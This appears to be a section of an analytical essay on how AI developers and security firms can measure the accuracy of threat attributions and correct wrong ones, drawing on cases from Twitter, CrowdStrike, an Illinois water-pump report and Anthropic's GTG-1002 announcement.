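A second company that names the same culprit may be repeating the first company's mistake. Thirteen of the 15 practitioners stressed the importance of past incidents and threat intelligence in analysing new cases. This is sensible, but it lets errors spread. Suppose that 15 of a developer's 100 attributions are wrong, and that a security firm repeats 10 of those errors because it used the developer's reports to label servers in its own database. Anyone who checks the developer's attributions against the firm's findings will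 count only 5 of the 15 errors.

A second company's judgment is better evidence if its investigators made it before reading the first company's report. If OpenAI's investigators had written down in 2024 who they thought was behind the accounts they later matched to an Anthropic case, that note would be an independent check on Anthropic, unlike a judgment they made after reading Anthropic's report.

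The claims these sources settle are also not a random sample. Suppose a developer assigns 80% confidence to 40 claims and 32 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Indictments and leaks confirm 12 of the right ones, but only one of the eight errors becomes public. Among the resolved claims, 12 of 13 are right, or 92%, and the developer looks underconfident. The bias could also go the other way, because a wrongly accused company has a strong motive to prove its innocence. Anyone who publishes such a record should therefore say how many claims remain unresolved.

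### What can a developer measure in the meantime?

A developer can run a blind analysis by giving its raw records to a second team without revealing what the first team concluded. The second team needs all the records, because a selection made by the first team would hint at its conclusion. If the second team reaches a similar probability, the conclusion probably didn't depend on one investigator's hunch or on knowing the suspect's name in advance. Blind analysis still can't detect a good false flag, since two teams that saw the copied header in Olympic Destroyer might both have blamed Lazarus.

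How often analysts disagree over many cases sets a minimum for their error rate. If two analysts name different culprits in 30 of 100 cases, at least one of them is wrong each time, so at least 30 of their 200 answers (15%) are wrong. Analysts who always agree could still be wrong every time, because they could make the same mistakes. They can also agree out of habit. If two analysts each blamed China in a random 90% of cases and Russia in the rest, without looking at the evidence, they would agree about 82% of the time.

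Measuring accuracy itself requires test cases with known answers. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015) describes a dataset from a 2013 hacking contest at the DEF CON security conference. The researchers chose the contest because they knew which team was behind each attack, which is seldom possible with real hacking. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016) used data from the contest to test software that first narrowed down the suspects. Adding that step raised the share of attackers the software identified correctly from 37% to 62%.

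Those figures don't carry over to threat reports, because the contest had a fixed list of suspects and no hidden clients. But a developer could run a similar test by hiring people to act as propagandists, contractors and false-flag operators on test accounts, and mixing those accounts into its investigators' ordinary work. It could ask the investigators for probabilities and calculate a Brier score within months. The score would measure their skill only on cases that somebody at the company had thought of, which might be easier than real ones.

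A developer can also record probabilities privately, even if its lawyers won't let it publish percentages. The Canadian analysts' numbers appeared only in internal versions of their reports. On the day it publishes a report, the developer would write down each claim, its probability and the evidence that would settle it. Someone outside the investigation would review the list every year and mark each claim true, false or unresolved. This would measure calibration on real cases, though only those where the truth emerged.

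The later reviews would be useful even for unresolved claims. If investigators are well calibrated, new evidence should, on average, raise their estimates about as much as it lowers them. If a developer's "80%" claims average 65% when its investigators reassess them two years later, the developer was overconfident by its own later judgment. This check would miss any mistake that the investigators made both times.

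Outsiders would have to trust that nobody had edited the list. To let them check, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of it on the first day. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one probability would produce a different string. A reviewer who later received the list could recalculate the hash to confirm that the list was the original.

### Has anyone published a record?

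Companies publish their attribution methods more readily than their results. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, for example, explains how a security company scores evidence and tests for bias. It is hard to find a published record of how often an AI developer's or security firm's attributions proved correct.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on technical sophistication. When they removed sophistication from the formula, the six riskiest actors stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed, so the ranking doesn't depend much on that factor. The study doesn't test whether Anthropic correctly identified anyone, and the researchers anonymised the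 actors.

The study shows that Anthropic can keep consistent records on hundreds of accounts, with 13,873 observed actions sorted into standard categories. Where its investigators also attributed the activity to an actor, they could add the probability they gave that attribution and, later, anything they learned about who the actor was.

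## How should a wrong attribution be corrected?

By the time a developer learns that an attribution was wrong, a newspaper may have printed it, another platform may have banned someone because of it, and a security firm may have copied it into a database. AI developers have published few corrections, so the most useful examples come from a social media company, a security firm and a state intelligence centre.

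### Twitter's Venezuelan accounts

In January 2018, Twitter (2018) said it had identified 3,841 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that Facebook had also blamed for interfering in the 2016 US election. It notified roughly 1.4 million people in the United States who had interacted with accounts potentially connected to the agency. In October it published an archive of tweets for researchers.

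On 8 February 2019, Twitter removed 228 of the accounts from its data because it now believed a different network, in Venezuela, had run them. Twitter found the mistake itself, but at least a year after making it. Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reports that one reason for the confusion was that the people behind both sets of accounts had signed up using the same fairly obscure internet phone provider. That was a reasonable clue, but unrelated customers can use the same provider.

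The 228 accounts were only 6% of the total, but they posted so much that they distorted the picture of 2017. The Russian agency had seemed to tweet far more in mid-2017 than during the election, and the Senate Intelligence Committee posted an exhibit showing this surge at a hearing in August 2018. Bloomberg News reported the same month that stories copied from one partisan website made up as much as 95% of the agency's English-language activity in October 2017. According to researchers at Clemson University, the corrected data showed no surge.

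Bloomberg News told its readers on 20 February that the change had invalidated central parts of its article, and the Clemson researchers began revising their database. Both could work out what the correction affected because Twitter had published its data. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms often used to release such data so that outsiders could examine their findings. If Twitter had published only a few paragraphs about a Russian surge, outsiders would have struggled to tell which conclusions depended on the 228 accounts. Readers of AI developers' threat reports would face the same difficulty, because those reports usually come without the underlying data.

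Twitter did less to correct its original post. The text still gives the total as 3,841, with an asterisk and a footnote about the mistake. The mistake probably had little effect on the post's figures on the 2016 election, since most of the misidentified accounts came online in mid-2017.

Because Twitter was cautious about a group of accounts in January 2019, it had nothing to retract when it published new findings that June. In January it disclosed 764 accounts in Venezuela that behaved like suspected Russian ones, but said it could not definitively tie them to a foreign government's operation. In June it disclosed 33 more accounts directly connected to that group. Despite early signs of a link to the Russian agency, Twitter now thought a commercial company in Venezuela had run them.

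### CrowdStrike's howitzers

In December 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that Fancy Bear, a hacking group it links to Russian military intelligence, had hidden malware in an Android app that Ukrainian soldiers used to aim howitzers. Its summary of the findings, *Danger Close* (2016), also claimed that Ukraine had lost over 80% of its D-30 howitzers in two years of war. CrowdStrike had taken this figure from a Russian blogger, who cited data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank.

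The IISS had lowered its estimate of Ukraine's howitzers because it had reassessed the numbers and moved some units to another category, mostly for the period before the war, not because Russia had destroyed them. *Think Tank*, a Voice of America story, reports that CrowdStrike never contacted the institute or the Ukrainian officer who made the app. In early January, Ukraine's defence ministry disputed the losses, but its denial got less attention than the original report.

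CrowdStrike revised its report on 23 March 2017, two days after VOA published the IISS's objection and 91 days after the report came out. Most of those 91 days had passed before anybody asked the IISS, the source of the figures, whether they were right. The institute did not know about CrowdStrike's claim until VOA asked about it in February.

According to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017), CrowdStrike replaced the 80% figure with losses of 15–20% and removed its link to the blogger. It also deleted a sentence, which SecurityWeek had quoted, suggesting that the malware might have contributed to the losses. A spokeswoman said the update did not affect the "core premise" that Fancy Bear had put malware in the app.

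The number of howitzers Ukraine lost is very weak evidence of who wrote the malware. The analyst Jeffrey Carr disputed the attribution on other grounds, saying that people outside Russia had obtained the malware's source code. The loss figures mattered to a separate claim, that the hack had helped Russian forces destroy Ukrainian guns. CrowdStrike should have said plainly that this claim had lost its main support.

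Its online summary is also inconsistent. A note at the top gives the new figure for the "amended" estimate but doesn't mention that CrowdStrike had misread the data. The key points further down still include the claim about "over 80% of D-30 howitzers", so someone who skips to them will come away with the wrong number.

### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011 an intelligence centre in Illinois reported that someone using a Russian internet address had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump. Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, explained that the person who logged in was Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. Five months before the pump failed, the utility had phoned him and asked him to look at some data, and he logged in from Russia, where he was on holiday with his family.

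Mimlitz's username appeared in the log next to the Russian address. Somebody assumed that a hacker had stolen his password, and nobody called him to check. Associated Press (2011) quoted him as saying that a quick phone call "would have defused the whole thing immediately".

The centre sent out its report on 10 November. It was not meant for the public, but a security consultant blogged about it, and according to Time's *Hackers Blow Up Illinois Water Utility…or Not* the media frenzy began on 18 November. By then ICS-CERT, a US government team that handles attacks on industrial systems, was already investigating. On 23 November, ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) said that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia.

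Developers could copy two things ICS-CERT did. It rejected the hacking claim while still investigating why the pump had failed, since investigators don't need a new explanation to see that the old one lacks support. It also named the utility, which it normally avoids doing, because the false story already had. A correction should reach at least as wide an audience as the original claim, even if nobody meant to publish that claim.

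The press had the correct story within two weeks, but the authorities seemed less interested in learning from the mistake. The Illinois State Police told Zetter that agencies including the Department of Homeland Security had written the report, while a department official called it the centre's own product. The police also said the centre's internal review was looking at how the report had leaked. Someone should have been given the job of finding out why nobody called Mimlitz.

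### Two changes in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

Anthropic accused a group, GTG-1002, of using Claude for espionage, and corrected a factual error in the announcement a day later, on 14 November 2025. It changed its description of the attackers' activity from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the original rate was probably too high by a factor of hundreds. A dated note at the end of the page gives both wordings. This is much clearer than CrowdStrike's note, though it doesn't explain how the mistake happened.

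The correction reached only part of the press. Fortune (2025) quoted the new sentence the same day, but Hoodline (2025) and LexisNexis (2025) carry the original rate. The error has no bearing on who the attackers were. Several requests per second is too fast for a person, so the corrected figure still supports Anthropic's claim that Claude did most of the work. But anyone who read the uncorrected version would greatly overestimate the scale of the attack.

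Anthropic has published no such note about its attribution, although its wording has also varied. The announcement expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but in September 2026 Anthropic called what is presumably the same operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

This difference doesn't prove that the judgment changed, because the September report also uses "suspected state-sponsored groups" to describe actors in general. If the judgment didn't change, repeating "high confidence" would have made that clear. If it did, Anthropic should say so in a note on the November announcement, where the only listed changes are the request rate and an extra link.

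Malpedia's database lists Anthropic's September report under 37 case numbers, but not under GTG-1002. Someone who looks up GTG-1002 there therefore has little reason to open that report and notice the difference.

Attributions that an AI developer has publicly withdrawn are hard to find. Even a developer whose attributions each have a 95% chance of being right should expect about three mistakes in 60. If it has withdrawn none of the 60, the most likely explanation is that nobody has found the mistakes, or that the company quietly stopped repeating them. The lack of withdrawals could also be because most attributions are recent, or because developers are very good at making them.

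### Errors, doubts and withdrawals

A developer that changes a report should make clear what kind of change it is, because readers need to do different things in response.

| What has changed | Example | What the developer should publish |
|---|---|---|
| A fact was wrong, but the attribution stands | Anthropic's request rate | The old and new facts, and any conclusion that depended on the old one |
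| The attribution has become less likely | A claim falls from 85% to 65% | Both probabilities, and what caused the change |
| The attribution no longer has enough support | Twitter's 228 accounts; the Illinois pump | A plain withdrawal, with a new attribution only if there is good evidence for one |

A developer can lower a probability without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose it thinks there is an 85% chance that Brightwater, the marketing firm in the earlier example, ran some accounts. It then learns that a former employee had kept copies of the firm's timesheets, and lowers its estimate to 65%. The first estimate may have been sensible given the evidence at the time. If the developer treats every reduction as an admission of error, its investigators will avoid making any. Publishing increases in the same way would help make revisions seem normal.

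The most awkward case is when a claim is still probable but falls below the developer's threshold for naming. Suppose a developer names a ministry only if it is at least 95% sure. It named one at 96%, and new evidence has cut its confidence to 80%. Leaving the name on the page continues the accusation, so the reasons for not publishing a name at 80% are also reasons to remove it. But announcing that there is now an 80% chance the ministry did it would still accuse the ministry.

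Alternatively, the developer could say only that the evidence no longer meets its standard for naming anyone. That is true, but some readers will wrongly conclude that the ministry has been cleared. Giving the number is probably better when the accused is a government, because officials elsewhere may already have acted on the original claim and need to know how likely it still is. The vaguer statement seems fairer to a private person or a small firm, since an "80% chance" from a large company could ruin them.

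### What a correction rule should cover

Every threat report should have a dated list of changes that gives the old judgment, the new one and the reason. The developer also has to correct the text, including headings and summaries, or it will repeat CrowdStrike's mistake. It should keep earlier versions available so that people can see what earlier readers relied on. But if it wrongly accused a private person, it should remove their name from the old versions too.

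The developer should also directly notify everyone it gave the claim to, such as government agencies, other platforms and journalists it briefed. This requires keeping a list of them from the start. Twitter notified 1.4 million people about its original findings, so a developer should be able to contact a few dozen organisations about a correction. They should hear about it before ordinary readers do, because they may have banned an account or opened an investigation based on the claim. Giving each claim a label, such as "GTG-1002: sponsor", would help database maintainers find the entry to change.

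Before naming a company or a person, the developer should normally ask them for a response. Contacting a suspect can warn them, but the developer has usually banned the accounts by the time it publishes, so a guilty suspect probably already knows they were detected. If the police are still investigating, or a victim could be in danger, the developer can wait until the day of publication to invite a reply.

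Many replies will be useless as evidence because guilty and innocent parties are about equally likely to issue a general denial. Bloomberg Law's story about OpenAI's February report quotes one that begins "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned". Mimlitz's explanation was more useful because investigators could check it against the logs and the phone records, but he could give it only because he knew which login they were asking about. The developer therefore has to tell the accused roughly what the evidence is, for example that an account used the firm's letterhead in March.

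Anyone the developer names should also be able to appeal after publication. Appeals against bans aren't enough, because the person named may never have had an account. Someone who didn't work on the original investigation should decide the appeal by a fixed deadline. Until then, the report should carry a note that the named party disputes the attribution. A foreign ministry could abuse this by appealing against everything, so the developer could reasonably reject an appeal that contains no new facts or arguments.

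When an attribution changes, the developer should review the related bans, but many of them will still be justified. The 228 accounts that Twitter reattributed from Russia to Venezuela belonged to a trolling network in either case, so the change was no reason to restore them. But Twitter did give legitimate users back a few of the accounts it had linked to the Russian agency. Bans need the closest review when the developer treated ambiguous requests as malicious because of who it thought the user was.

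Indicators of compromise need a similar check. A domain that spreads malware is dangerous whoever registered it, so security teams should keep blocking it and change only the attribution. If an address turns out to belong to someone innocent, like the one Mimlitz connected from on holiday, the developer should withdraw it and ask recipients to remove any blocks.

### The case against visible corrections

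A company or person that a developer wrongly accuses may sue for defamation. A correction can sometimes reduce the developer's legal risk, though its lawyers may worry that it looks like an admission. Under England's Defamation Act 1996, a publisher can offer to make amends with a correction, an apology and compensation. If the other side refuses, the publisher can use the offer as a defence, unless it knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false. Many American states also limit damages after a prompt retraction, though some of these laws protect only traditional news media.

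Legal risk is a poor guide to which mistakes need correcting. A developer that acts only when someone threatens to sue would probably neglect errors about foreign governments, which seldom sue over them, and about people who can't afford a lawyer.

Companies might also publish less if they have to correct their mistakes in public. CrowdStrike's experience gives them some reason to fear public corrections. It was the first to link the hacking of the Democratic Party's computers to Russia, and VOA reported that questions about its Ukraine report added to existing scepticism about the evidence for that link, although they didn't disprove it. But CrowdStrike corrected its figures only after a journalist had exposed the problem, so staying silent probably wouldn't have protected its reputation.

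Twitter is a more encouraging example. Four months after removing the 228 accounts, it released six more datasets, acknowledged that "mistakes can happen" and used one of the datasets to update its attribution of the Venezuelan network. One company's behaviour over a few months is weak evidence. Still, since a report that describes the misuse without naming anyone contains no accusation to retract, a correction rule would mainly discourage companies from naming people on thin evidence, and some of those names should stay unpublished anyway.

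A correction that contains too much detail can also help actors avoid detection. Twitter officials mentioned the shared phone provider to Bloomberg News, whose story doesn't name it, so other propagandists couldn't learn from the story which provider to use if they wanted to look Russian. But the Russian agency knew which provider it had used and could have switched. Twitter could have said only that the accounts shared a technical feature with the Russian network that turned out to be less distinctive than it had thought. This would have explained the correction to readers without telling the agency what to change.

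Keeping quiet about the new judgment itself is harder to justify. It could make sense for a short time if the real culprits are still active and don't know that investigators have found them. After that, silence mostly helps the culprits, especially if they planted evidence to make someone else look responsible.
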